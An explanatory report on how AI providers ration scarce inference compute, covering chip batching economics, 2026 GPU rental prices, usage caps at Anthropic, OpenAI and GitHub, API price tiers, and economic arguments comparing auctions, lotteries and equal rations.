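# How Scarce AI Inference Compute Should Be Allocated Among Users

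## What is scarce when AI models run short of computing capacity?

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on specialised chips in data centres, and every answer occupies some of those chips for a time. This work is called inference, as distinct from training, which builds the model. Companies that run models and give others access to them are called providers. They offer access through a chat app or an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. At some hours, and in some months, a provider receives more requests than its chips can handle. It then has to decide who gets an answer at once, who waits and who gets none, and it can use prices, queues or limits on each person's use to do this. Few trials have compared these methods on AI models, so much of the evidence comes from businesses that faced the problem earlier, including cloud companies with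 spare machines and electricity suppliers at peak hours.

The scarce resource is chip time at particular hours. Providers count and price their output in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word, but there is no fixed stock of tokens to share out. The number of tokens a chip produces in an hour depends on how many users share it, how much text each submits and how quickly each expects a reply.

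### How chips serve many users at once

Chips serve a request in two steps. In the first, prefill, they process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results in memory. In the second, decoding, they produce the reply one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model's weights from memory. The weights are the numbers learned in training, about a trillion of them in a large model. Fetching them takes as long for one user as for five hundred, so providers group requests into batches, and each pass over the weights adds one token to every reply in the batch.

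Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate by a research group that tracks AI trends, puts numbers on this. It models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for users who each submit 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. With B users in the batch, the time to finish it, in milliseconds, is roughly the larger of two quantities, 869 + 0.5B and 1.5B. The first is the time the chips spend moving data, and the 869 in it is the cost of fetching the weights a thousand times, which does not depend on B. The second is the time they spend on arithmetic, which grows with every user. The chips can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Putting three batch sizes into the formula gives these speeds:

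| Users in the batch | Time to finish the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 seconds | 667,000 | 384 |

Between 100 and 869 users, the rack's total output rises sixfold while each user's speed falls by about 30%. Beyond 869, a bigger batch slows everyone down without raising total output. Real racks are much slower than the formula predicts. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a close predecessor, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Long prompts have a larger effect. At 25,000 tokens, a typical length for AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps), total output stops rising at a batch of only 130 users.

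Providers must run interactive work, which needs an answer within seconds, in small batches, but they can run deferrable work, which can wait minutes or hours, in large ones. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) proves, for a simplified fleet, that one token of interactive service therefore displaces more than one token of deferrable service on the same chips. A user who needs text quickly uses more of the scarce capacity than one who accepts the same text an hour later. This difference matters for setting a fair or sensible price, but a single price per token doesn't reflect it.

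Zhu also describes two physical facts that limit how a provider can respond to a shortage. Providers cannot store chip time, so an hour in which a chip produces nothing is lost, though its owner has paid for it. Chips also cannot switch quickly between models, because loading a model means moving tens to hundreds of gigabytes of weights onto them. This takes seconds to minutes, during which the chips serve no one.

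### The busiest hour

Since a provider cannot load models fast enough to meet a sudden surge, it keeps enough copies running to cover its busiest hour, with some margin for a bad forecast. The cost depends on how much demand varies over the day. Zhu reports that on one public marketplace for inference, the hourly volume of tokens over 30 days was 2.6 times as high at the daily peak as at the trough. A provider with that pattern of demand and just enough chips for its peak would use 69% of them on average and about 38% in the quietest hour. With a safety margin of 10%, average use would fall to 63%.

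These figures come from one marketplace, and demand may well vary more over the day for a provider whose users live mostly in one part of the world. Still, they show that a data centre can be short of capacity in the afternoon and half empty a few hours earlier or later. Some providers already sell part of the idle time at a discount, usually half price, to customers whose work can wait. If more work moved out of the peak, the same chips could serve more people, and much of the case for changing prices or priorities by the hour rests on this.

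### Two markets, one for chips and one for tokens

Providers get chip time in one market and sell tokens in another, though news reports often treat the two as one. Some providers own their chips, usually called GPUs. Many also rent them from large cloud companies such as Amazon or from smaller specialists called neoclouds. Rentals are priced by the hour, but *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also brokers some rentals, describes a market in which most deals run for six months or longer and AI laboratories often sign for four or five years. A provider that runs short therefore cannot count on renting more chips the next day.

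In the token market, users pay per million tokens through an API, or pay a monthly subscription that comes with an allowance. Chip rent sets a minimum for what those tokens cost to produce. After correcting for real-world losses, Epoch AI estimated the output of the 72-chip rack at 400,000 tokens a second, or 1.44 billion an hour. At a rent of $4 per chip-hour, the rack costs $288 an hour, or 20 cents per million tokens. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a firm that publishes indices of chip rents, gives a similar range of $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens for open models on rented chips at full load. Full load is a generous assumption, and at 69% utilisation the 20 cents rises to 29. For prompts of 128,000 tokens, Epoch AI's estimates imply that the same chips produce about a fortieth of the output, so each token costs roughly forty times as much.

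Token prices need not follow chip rents, at least for a while. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, compared indices for the two markets and found that rents rose during 2026 while token prices plunged. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that between late August and late November, rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A low token price is thus poor evidence that chips are plentiful, because a provider fighting for customers may keep its price down and ration in some other way.

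### Ways of sharing out a fixed amount

Suppose a provider can serve three more requests in the next minute and five arrive. The most each sender would pay, called their willingness to pay, is 10, 6, 4, 2 and 1 cents respectively. At any price above 2 cents and up to 4 cents, exactly three senders buy. Economists call this a clearing price because the amount demanded equals the amount available. The three requests served are worth a total of 20 cents to their senders. This allocation is efficient, meaning that no other choice of three requests would have a higher total value. If the provider instead served requests in order of arrival, and that order were unrelated to value, the total would average 13.8 cents.

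Willingness to pay depends on income as well as benefit. In the example, the sender willing to pay 1 cent may be a student with an urgent need and very little money, while the sender willing to pay 10 cents may be a firm that would hardly notice the expense. An efficient allocation can therefore do badly on distributional fairness, which concerns how benefits and burdens are divided among people with different incomes and needs.

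Providers can allocate scarce capacity in several ways, and most combine more than one. In an auction, users submit bids and the provider serves the highest. With spot pricing, the provider sells spare capacity at a price that changes with supply and demand, usually for service that it may interrupt. Priority tiers have fixed prices, and the provider serves the more expensive tiers first when capacity is short. A queue makes users spend time waiting their turn. A usage cap limits how much one person may use in a period, regardless of how much they would pay. A free tier charges nothing but normally comes with a cap or a weaker model.

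### Is demand outrunning supply?

Nobody publishes a count of the world's inference capacity, so Epoch AI estimated it from hardware in May 2026. It assumed that the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, all served Kimi K2.6 at no less than 35 tokens a second for each user. On that assumption, these chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for prompts of 25,000, and 500 million for prompts of 128,000.

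Epoch AI had only proxies for demand. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and one outside estimate put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures probably consist mostly of input tokens, which take far less computation than output tokens. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Compared with the supply figures, that would have left ample capacity for short prompts at the end of 2025 and possibly none for the longest ones.

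The worry was that demand would outgrow capacity. Epoch AI estimated that capacity, for a model of fixed size, grows about 3.4 times a year, while the number of tokens that providers process had been growing about 10 times a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would nearly triple each year, and a fivefold surplus of capacity (20 billion against 4 billion) would disappear in about eighteen months.

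Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain. It did not know how large the models behind the token counts were, or how closely the leading companies' unpublished designs resemble Kimi K2.6. Prices also changed over the period. This weakens the tenfold figure the most, because some of the growth must come from people using more as tokens got cheaper, rather than wanting more at the same price. The counts also cover tokens that providers did serve, so the chips to serve them must have existed. If output grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4 times, then smaller models, better software or previously idle chips must have made up the difference. In the other direction, Epoch AI did not deduct the chips that companies use for training, so it overstated the capacity available to serve users.

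Epoch AI expected a compute crunch to raise the price of tokens from the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Phillips found that token prices have since fallen overall, though an index of all tokens could hide a rise for the largest models. The predicted move to smaller models fits later evidence better. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that businesses can get a lot done with a fairly cheap model, and that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

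### Chip rents in 2026

Chip rental prices are the nearest thing to a running measure of scarcity, but CF Benchmarks, which designs price indices, including one that could serve as the basis for financial contracts on computing, notes that no single transparent reference price is widely established. The indices cover different chips and different kinds of contract, so figures from different indices can't be joined into one series. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are a generation older than its B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, which belong to the Blackwell generation.

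SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports that a one-year contract for an H100 cost between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour during an earlier shortage in the first half of 2023, and between $1.45 and $1.95 by October 2025. SemiAnalysis put the typical one-year rent at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%, although many observers had expected rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

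Over the same months, its composite index for the H100, which draws heavily on sellers' open-market prices, barely moved, from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March. But from February nobody could get an H100 on demand, without a contract, because sellers had none left. SemiAnalysis explains that sellers of on-demand capacity post a fixed price and seldom change it, so in a shortage machines sell out before prices rise. The chip market was itself rationing first come, first served, at a price below the market-clearing price.

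Rents for newer chips rose faster. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) cites Ornn's index, in which an hour on a Blackwell chip went from $2.75 to $4.08 in the two months to April. The shortage also affected users of AI models. Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, against the 99.99% that established cloud companies usually maintain, and OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free chips for other products. Yet newer chips had been plentiful in November 2025, when the extra hourly rent for a B200 over an H200 shrank to 28 cents, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). By the spring it had widened again to $1.80.

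According to the newsletter ARPU, Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20% in the summer, while Meta and SpaceX were renting out servers. ARPU attributes this to computing capacity not being one interchangeable commodity, which is plausible because chips perform differently on different work. By 10 October, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) described bitter rivals forming alliances and executives stepping in personally to secure capacity.

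Within weeks, rental prices fell. According to the reports Parekh gathered, SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, about 23% below the going rate. On Ornn's index of completed deals, the price of the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, while the H200 had fallen 16% and the B200 about 9% since early November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who suspected that some start-ups had committed to more capacity than they could use.

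These falls are from a very high peak. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, published on 4 December, reports figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that the average B200 spot rent in November was still 28% above its May level. Rents on twelve-month contracts were up 22% and on twenty-four-month contracts 14%. The smaller rises on longer contracts may mean that both providers and customers expect rents to ease. They have some reason to, since JPMorgan forecasts, according to Parekh, that shipments of new AI chips will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

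The market went from shortage in 2023 to surplus in 2025, back to shortage by early 2026, and had begun to loosen again by December. Demand also rises and falls each day regardless of these shifts. A fleet with the profile that Zhu measured can be 69% busy on average and still have no spare chips at its peak hour, so a further surge makes some users wait. When rents fall, a provider can afford more chips for that hour, but it also pays for them overnight.

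## How do AI providers share out capacity today?

AI providers ration capacity mostly through usage limits and a few posted prices that don't change with demand. Chatbot users mostly face the limits, while API customers choose among three or four posted rates. Providers revise the limits every few months, and sometimes within weeks.

### Five-hour and weekly caps

Anthropic's Claude Pro plan works like many capped subscriptions. A session starts with the subscriber's first message, and the usage allowance resets five hours later. In a September 2025 version of *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, Anthropic promised Pro subscribers at least five times the free plan's usage per session at peak hours. It did not promise a fixed number of messages, because long conversations, attached files and larger models use up the allowance faster. It also reserved the right to add weekly or monthly caps.

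Anthropic introduced a weekly cap on Claude Code, its coding agent, on 28 August 2025, according to Vonk (2026) in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*. Anthropic told VentureBeat that some customers were sharing accounts or reselling access, and it told subscribers that others were running the agent around the clock in the background. Most subscribers to its Max 20x plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model and 24 to 40 hours with Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber would have to run at least two agents at once to use up the Sonnet allowance.

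When GitHub tightened its limits in April 2026, it explained that session limits keep the service from overloading at peak times, while weekly limits contain the cost of long jobs that run in parallel. Session limits are a crude way to prevent overload, since they also stop a subscriber at three in the morning, when chips are idle.

### Anthropic's peak hours

In March 2026 Anthropic tried to move subscribers' work out of the busiest hours, first with a bonus and then with a penalty. From 13 to 28 March it doubled the five-hour allowance on the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans outside the peak hours of 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*. People in both New York and London are at work during those peak hours.

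On 27 March, PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that users on the Free, Pro and Max plans now used up their session limits faster during the same six hours. Thariq, a member of Anthropic's staff, said on X that weekly limits had not changed. About 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before, but only about 2% of Max 20x subscribers would notice a difference. The change worked like peak pricing, except that it used up more of a subscriber's allowance instead of charging more money. Subscribers who could wait until the evening could still do as much work in a week as before.

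The bonus expired on 28 March, and Anthropic has since dropped at least part of the penalty. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic also removed the peak-hours reduction for Claude Code on the Pro and Max plans and doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) linked the earlier caps to Anthropic struggling to meet developers' demand. The announcement covered neither the chat app nor the free plan, so faster metering may have continued there. TokenKarma's *Peak Hours and Usage Limits*, a third-party guide to providers' official pages, found no published peak schedule anywhere as of June.

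Anthropic also temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly cap by 50% for paying subscribers from 13 May, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). It extended the offer repeatedly. Vonk reports that when Anthropic announced the fourth extension on 18 August, it said it hoped to make the increase permanent but warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. It then settled on a smaller increase. Reece (2026), a blogger, quotes Anthropic's announcement that standard weekly limits would rise permanently by 25% from 14 September, which it acknowledged was 17% less than subscribers had at the time. If the original limit was 100, subscribers had 150 during the promotion and 125 afterwards.

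### ChatGPT's limits

After releasing its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI dropped the five-hour limits on Codex, its coding agent, and on ChatGPT Work, an agent for tasks such as building presentations. It restored them later the same summer, on 25 August, for subscribers to Plus, its $20-a-month plan. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Bad news* that Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex and ChatGPT, gave two reasons. He said the cap would help the company manage its computing resources while keeping weekly limits generous, and would protect new and casual users, who often used up a week's allowance by accident. Subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans kept only a weekly limit, though Sottiaux wrote that the five-hour cap could be extended to them within a couple of months.

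How much work a Plus allowance covers depends heavily on the model. According to Morph, a software vendor that restates OpenAI's figures, the five-hour allowance shortly before the release of GPT-6.2 covered 5 to 45 messages with GPT-6 Astra, or 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna, about seventy times as many. For either model, the upper figure is roughly nine times the lower one, so subscribers could hardly predict when their allowance would run out.

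OpenAI changed its usage limits again for December. Its *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* describes a single allowance for both products on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, measured in tokens. Instant chat, the quick mode for everyday questions, does not count towards it. A subscriber who runs out can wait for a reset, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits. Until December, according to *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026), someone who had used up the Codex allowance could still use ChatGPT's Thinking models for complex questions.

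Counting tokens follows chip time more closely than counting messages, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many tokens the allowance contains.

Subscribers felt a separate change in the same weeks, when OpenAI corrected a billing mistake it admitted making at the launch of GPT-6.2. Work had been using up too little of their allowance. Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, reports that after the correction, paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster. At the full 40%, the same allowance covers about 71% of the work it did before. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, published on 1 December, describes a Plus subscriber who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. This is one person's Reddit post, and a single large task could explain it.

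### GitHub Copilot

The code-hosting site GitHub sells a coding assistant called Copilot that runs models from several companies. On 20 April 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers to its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans so that it could serve existing ones, tightened those plans' session and weekly limits, and reserved Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model for the $39 Pro+ plan. It kept the free plan open (GitHub, 2026), so for a while new users could join Copilot for free but couldn't buy the $10 plan. The free plan probably used few chips. ChangeRadar's price tracker *GitHub Copilot* listed its limit in August as 50 chat requests a month.

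On 1 June GitHub began charging by use. Each plan now includes a monthly allowance of credits, and each request uses credits at the model's listed API price. Suggestions that complete a line of code remain free. GitHub promised to loosen its usage limits once the new billing began, but it no longer lets subscribers who run out continue with a cheaper model.

GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) announced that sign-ups for individual plans would reopen gradually over a couple of weeks from 17 June, though ChangeRadar still listed the paid plans as paused in late August. New business customers paying by card or PayPal could join from 1 September, but had to pay for each seat before anyone could use it (GitHub, 2026).

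### How light users pay for heavy ones

Under a flat fee, people who use little pay more per token than people who use a lot. GitHub gave this as a reason for leaving its old system, in which a quick question could cost the user as much as a coding session of several hours. By April, it was common for a handful of requests to cost GitHub more than the monthly fee.

Under Copilot's new credits, subscribers still pay different prices for the same amount of usage. In August, ChangeRadar listed $15 of credits a month on the $10 Pro plan, $70 on the $39 Pro+ plan and $200 on the $100 Max plan. A Pro subscriber who uses all the credits pays 67 cents for each dollar's worth of tokens at API prices. One who uses only $3 of them pays $3.33, five times as much. A Max subscriber who uses all the credits pays 50 cents.

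ChatGPT's plans follow a similar pattern. In a May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, Pro came with either 5 or 20 times the limits of Plus. If those correspond to the $100 and $200 plans, the $100 plan cost the same per unit of allowance as Plus and the $200 plan cost half as much, so OpenAI was offering a bulk discount on capacity that it was also rationing.

A light user who pays more per token than a heavy user subsidises them only if the fee is more than it costs to serve the light user and less than it costs to serve the heavy one. Providers do not publish these costs, but Epoch AI's figures for an open model give a rough illustration. They are about 20 cents per million output tokens for short prompts and $8 for very long ones.

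Suppose two people subscribe to a $20 monthly plan. One asks for 20 replies a day of 1,000 tokens each, all from short prompts. Those 600,000 tokens a month cost the provider about 12 cents. The other runs agents that write 10 million tokens a month from very long prompts, which costs the provider $80. The provider loses $60 on the heavy user and needs the surplus from about three light users to cover it. Frontier models may cost more to run than this, but agents can often reuse text that the chips have already processed, which makes them cheaper. The fee also has to help pay for staff, training and free users.

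Light users may not have covered the whole loss, since GitHub wrote that it had absorbed much of the rising cost. Flat fees often come with caps, partly because a cap limits how large the loss can become. Below the cap, though, an extra request costs the subscriber nothing, and the reset date can affect when subscribers send requests more than how busy the chips are. Vonk, for example, schedules heavy coding work for just after the weekly allowance resets, which may not be a quiet time for Anthropic.

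### Complaints about changing limits

Subscribers complain at least as much about not knowing what they have bought as about the caps themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI generally state allowances as multiples of another plan or as wide ranges, and can change the underlying quantity without changing the description. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, presented Anthropic's August announcement as an increase, but Reece had to read the announcement several times before concluding that it was "actually bad news".

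How a provider announces a cut also matters to the people affected. PiunikaWeb reported that users had complained for days in March before anyone at Anthropic replied, and that the explanation came in a staff member's thread on X rather than an official statement. In April, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, contrasted GitHub's official notice of its cuts with the confusion Anthropic had caused that same day over whether Claude Code would require a $100 plan. GitHub also offered refunds to individual subscribers who cancelled before 20 May, covering the current month on monthly plans and the remaining time on annual ones. By May, *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software developers, was asking whether capacity shortages had made Anthropic hostile to developers.

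OpenAI met a similar reaction when it merged its limits. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* quotes a subscriber who described the change in those words. OpenAI replied that it expected most users not to wait for resets more often than before. This may prove true, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing the size of the old and new allowances.

Terms of service give subscribers little to rely on in such disputes. Besides Anthropic's clause on further caps, TokenKarma quotes Google's warning that Gemini's limits "may change without notice, including due to capacity constraints". Wording like this probably weakens a breach-of-contract claim, although consumer law in some countries restricts how far a company can change a paid service unilaterally.

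### Fixed price levels in the API

Customers who pay by the token mostly choose among posted levels of service. On 31 October 2026, Zhu collected the prices of these levels from a large model router, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The table gives the median ratio of each level's price to the standard price of the same model from the same provider.

| Level | What the customer gets | Median price, standard = 1 |
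|---|---|---|
| Priority | Faster or more reliable service when capacity is short | 2.00 |
| Standard | Ordinary interactive service | 1.00 |
| Flex | Slower answers, or none at busy times | 0.50 |
| Batch | Completion within a day | 0.50 |

A job that costs $10 at the standard rate would cost $20 with priority and $5 if it can wait. Zhu observes that these ratios are round numbers set by policy and stay the same whether the fleet is full or idle. If too much batch work arrives, the provider makes it queue or limits how much each customer may submit. Prices on secondary markets for inference capacity are well below the providers' own, so the posted price does not always reflect what capacity is worth at the time.

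Few providers have varied their API prices by time of day. From February to September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek cut prices by 50% for its V3 model and 75% for its R1 model between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, which is overnight in China. Because the schedule was fixed in advance, it could encourage use in predictably quiet hours but could not respond to a sudden surge in demand.

A large customer can also reserve capacity. Under the Scale Tier that OpenAI offered in 2025, a company bought a set number of tokens per minute on a particular model for at least 30 days, and paid whether it used them or not. Reservations move part of the risk of idle chips from the provider to the customer, and leave less capacity for everyone who pays by the token.

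### Who comes first when money is not enough

Even a very rich customer may be unable to buy all the capacity it wants. On 28 June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply as much capacity as Meta had asked for (summarised in Constantin 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). The limits also affected several other Google clients, though less severely. Meta, which had used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams, then told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. It was already moving work to its own model, Muse Spark.

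Google and Meta declined to comment, so the account rests on unnamed sources. It does not explain why Google rationed Meta instead of charging more. Google may have wanted to protect other customers or its own products, or a contract may have fixed the price. Meta economised and switched to a substitute, as one would expect if the price had risen.

Providers seldom publish an order of priority among customers, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did so on X in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5 had raised demand. OpenAI would first make sure that existing paying ChatGPT users got more usage than before the release. It would then serve API customers up to the capacity already allocated to them, which left room for about 30% growth. Next it would improve the free version of ChatGPT, and finally it would serve new API demand.

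Under this order, free users ranked ahead of companies willing to pay for new API use. GitHub's pause in April also favoured existing customers over new ones willing to pay. Both companies were protecting relationships they already had, which was less efficient if the newcomers' requests were worth more. However, OpenAI did not guarantee free users a fixed amount of use. According to TokenKarma, its help centre described the free plan's limits as dynamic and dependent on factors including system conditions.

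### Restrictions for safety

Providers sometimes withhold a model because people might misuse it, which can look like a shortage from outside. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for about nine months, citing the risk of misuse. The model could run on a single computer, so more chips would not have sped up its release. By contrast, Anthropic raised Claude Code's limits on the day it announced its deal for SpaceX's chips, as you would expect if a lack of capacity had kept the limits low.

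Both motives can also apply at once, because a powerful new model is often both expensive to run and risky to release. A provider that limits such a model to a few selected customers could raise the price instead, which might solve the capacity problem but would not keep the model from a dangerous buyer who could afford it.

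## When does selling to the highest bidder do the most good?

When chips run short, providers mostly keep prices fixed and ration capacity with usage caps and queues. Some capacity then goes to people who barely care about it, while others who would pay more have to wait. A clearing price would prevent this, but whether it would also do the most good depends on how much a dollar is worth to each bidder.

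### What a clearing price maximises

At a clearing price, every buyer is willing to pay at least that price, and no one who stays out would pay more than it. Moving a slot from a buyer to a non-buyer therefore cannot raise the total willingness to pay of the people who get slots, and usually lowers it. The payments cancel out, since each dollar a buyer loses is a dollar the seller gains. The provider doesn't need to know anything about its users, because they decide for themselves whether to pay the price.

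This reasoning treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. But people with little money bid less for the same benefit, so bids can be a poor measure of benefit when incomes are very unequal, as Kominers and Dworczak (2025) point out in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*.

To compare how much good different allocation methods do, economists can multiply each person's willingness to pay by a welfare weight, which reflects how much a dollar is worth to that person. If a dollar is worth four times as much to a student as to a lawyer, a student who would pay $30 benefits as much as a lawyer who would pay $120. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as is commonly assumed, the student has a quarter of the lawyer's income.

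Efficiency is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Measurement cannot settle what the weights should be, so any ranking that uses them is partly a moral judgement. Distributional fairness is a further question, because two methods can produce the same total benefit while one gives nearly all of it to the rich.

### Four users and two slots

Suppose a provider has two free slots in a busy hour and four users each want one. A and B are rich and would pay $40 and $100. C and D are poor and would pay $30 and $10, but a dollar is worth four times as much to them as it is to A and B. If we multiply the poor users' bids by four to account for this, a slot is worth 40 to A, 100 to B, 120 to C and 40 to D.

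| Method | Who gets a slot | Total benefit | What the provider has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the highest bidders | A and B | 140 | The bids |
| Free lottery | Any two, at random | 150 on average | That nobody enters twice |
| Free slots for those who benefit most | B and C | 220 | What a dollar is worth to each user |
| Sale at $30, with the revenue shared equally | A and B | 230 | The bids, and who is entitled to a share |

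In the sale at $30, C would gain nothing by buying, so C stays out. A and B pay $60 in total, and the provider gives each of the four users $15. A ends up 25 better off, B 85, and C and D 60 each.

Providers don't know how much a dollar is worth to each user, so they can't reliably identify B and C. If they asked, every user would have a reason to claim to be poor. A provider that could verify incomes might multiply poor users' bids by four, which would rank C first and B second. But few people would want to share their tax returns with an AI company, and two people with the same income can still differ in how badly they need money.

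The rebate needs less information, but it attracts people who only want the money. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour warn in a 2018 draft of *Redistribution through Markets* that paying people whether or not they trade encourages excess entry and can exceed the budget. This objection is serious for AI compute because opening a second account with a provider takes a few minutes.

The rebate moves $30 from A and B to C and D without changing who gets a slot. Each dollar is worth 3 more to C and D than to A and B, so the total rises by 90.

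If the provider keeps the revenue, that gain disappears. The 140 in the table then assumes that a dollar does as much good for the provider as for a rich user. Users gain only 80 from the sale, all of it going to A and B, compared with 150 from the lottery. The sale would beat the lottery only if the provider's $60 did more than 70 worth of good. It might if the provider bought more chips, but probably not if the money went to well-off shareholders.

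The lottery's lead over a plain sale also depends on a dollar being worth much more to the poor than to the rich. If it were worth less than 3.5 times as much, the sale would do better. At twice as much, the lottery would average only 110.

### Equal shares of essential goods

Selling at the market price and giving cash to the poor is an old proposal, which the economist James Tobin supported for most goods but not for essentials. According to Dimand (2003), he wanted means-tested cash transfers that left market prices alone, combined with equal distribution of essential commodities outside the market. Tobin named this view in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970).

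Some uses of AI might qualify, such as help with a benefits claim for someone who can't afford an adviser, but it would be hard to argue that an agent writing code all night does. Tobin's view therefore supports a basic allowance for everyone more than equal shares of all capacity. Tobin also stressed that the choice between prices and quotas depends on how much supply responds to price. Sharing today's chips equally doesn't reduce the total, but a permanently low price may give providers less reason to buy chips for next year.

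Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, turned the question of equal shares into a formula. Weitzman considered goods that a society wants to distribute by need, whatever people earn, and assumed that a person buys

A − Bλp + ε

units at price p. Here λ is the worth of a dollar to that person, ε is how far their need lies above or below the average, and A and B are constants. In the ideal distribution, each person gets the average amount plus their own ε, which is what they would buy if all incomes were equal. An equal ration misses this ideal because it ignores differences in need, and its average squared error is the variance of ε. A clearing price misses it because purchases depend on income, and its average squared error is B²p² times the variance of λ.

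If need and income are unrelated, as Weitzman assumed, these two quantities add up to the total variance in what people buy at the clearing price. Selling at that price therefore does better than equal rations when income accounts for less than half of the variance, and worse when it accounts for more.

Suppose monthly token use has a standard deviation of 300,000 among people with the same income and 400,000 across the whole population. Income then accounts for 44% of the variance, and a price gets tokens to those who need them better than equal rations would. If the standard deviation for the whole population were 450,000, income would account for 56% and equal rations would do better.

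Nobody has published this breakdown for AI. GitHub's customers used the same plan for quick questions and for coding sessions of several hours, so needs clearly vary a great deal, which favours prices. But software developers tend to be well paid, so some of what looks like greater need may be higher income. The income term also grows with the square of the price, so rationing looks better in a severe shortage than in a mild one.

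Weitzman left the revenue from the sale out of his analysis, but warned that what happens to it might matter more than anything else. It does matter most in the four-user example, where sharing out the revenue adds 90 to the total.

### What a bid reveals

Weitzman's test compares one price for all with one ration for all. Condorelli's *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources* (2013) allows any rule based on bids and on traits the seller can observe. The seller wants to give a limited number of identical objects to the people with the highest value, however it defines value, and must infer that value partly from their bids.

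Whether selling to the highest bidder does the most good depends on how the average value of serving a user changes as bids rise. If it rises throughout, an auction is best, even for a seller who cares nothing about revenue. If it falls throughout, the seller would like to favour low bidders but cannot, because everyone would then bid low. The seller should instead ignore the bids and use a lottery or a priority list based on observable traits.

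Condorelli gives an example in which people differ in how much they value an object and in what it costs them to raise money. Those who would pay 1 value the object at 3.1 on average, while those who would pay 2 value it at only 2 on average. In this example, people who value the object highly bid low because raising money costs them more. A small software company that borrows at a high interest rate might underbid a rich rival for the same reason.

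When average value rises with bids up to some point and then falls, Condorelli recommends an auction with a maximum bid and a lottery among those who reach it. This is nearly the same as selling below the clearing price and drawing lots. The seller has to ban resale, because otherwise the people willing to pay the most would buy the objects from the winners. Weitzman observed that allowing people to sell their rations leaves buyers and sellers better off, but the good may then not reach those who need it most. A provider that shares out capacity by lottery or equal allowance therefore has to police account sharing and reselling, which Anthropic complained about in 2025.

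### Why lower prices often miss the poor

A provider might try to help poorer users by holding its price below the market-clearing level. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) models a planner who runs a market without knowing how much each person values the good or money. If one side of the market is poorer on average, the best policy charges buyers more than sellers receive and divides the difference equally among the poorer side. If people on the same side differ greatly in wealth, and their behaviour reveals this, price controls may be better, even though they cause rationing.

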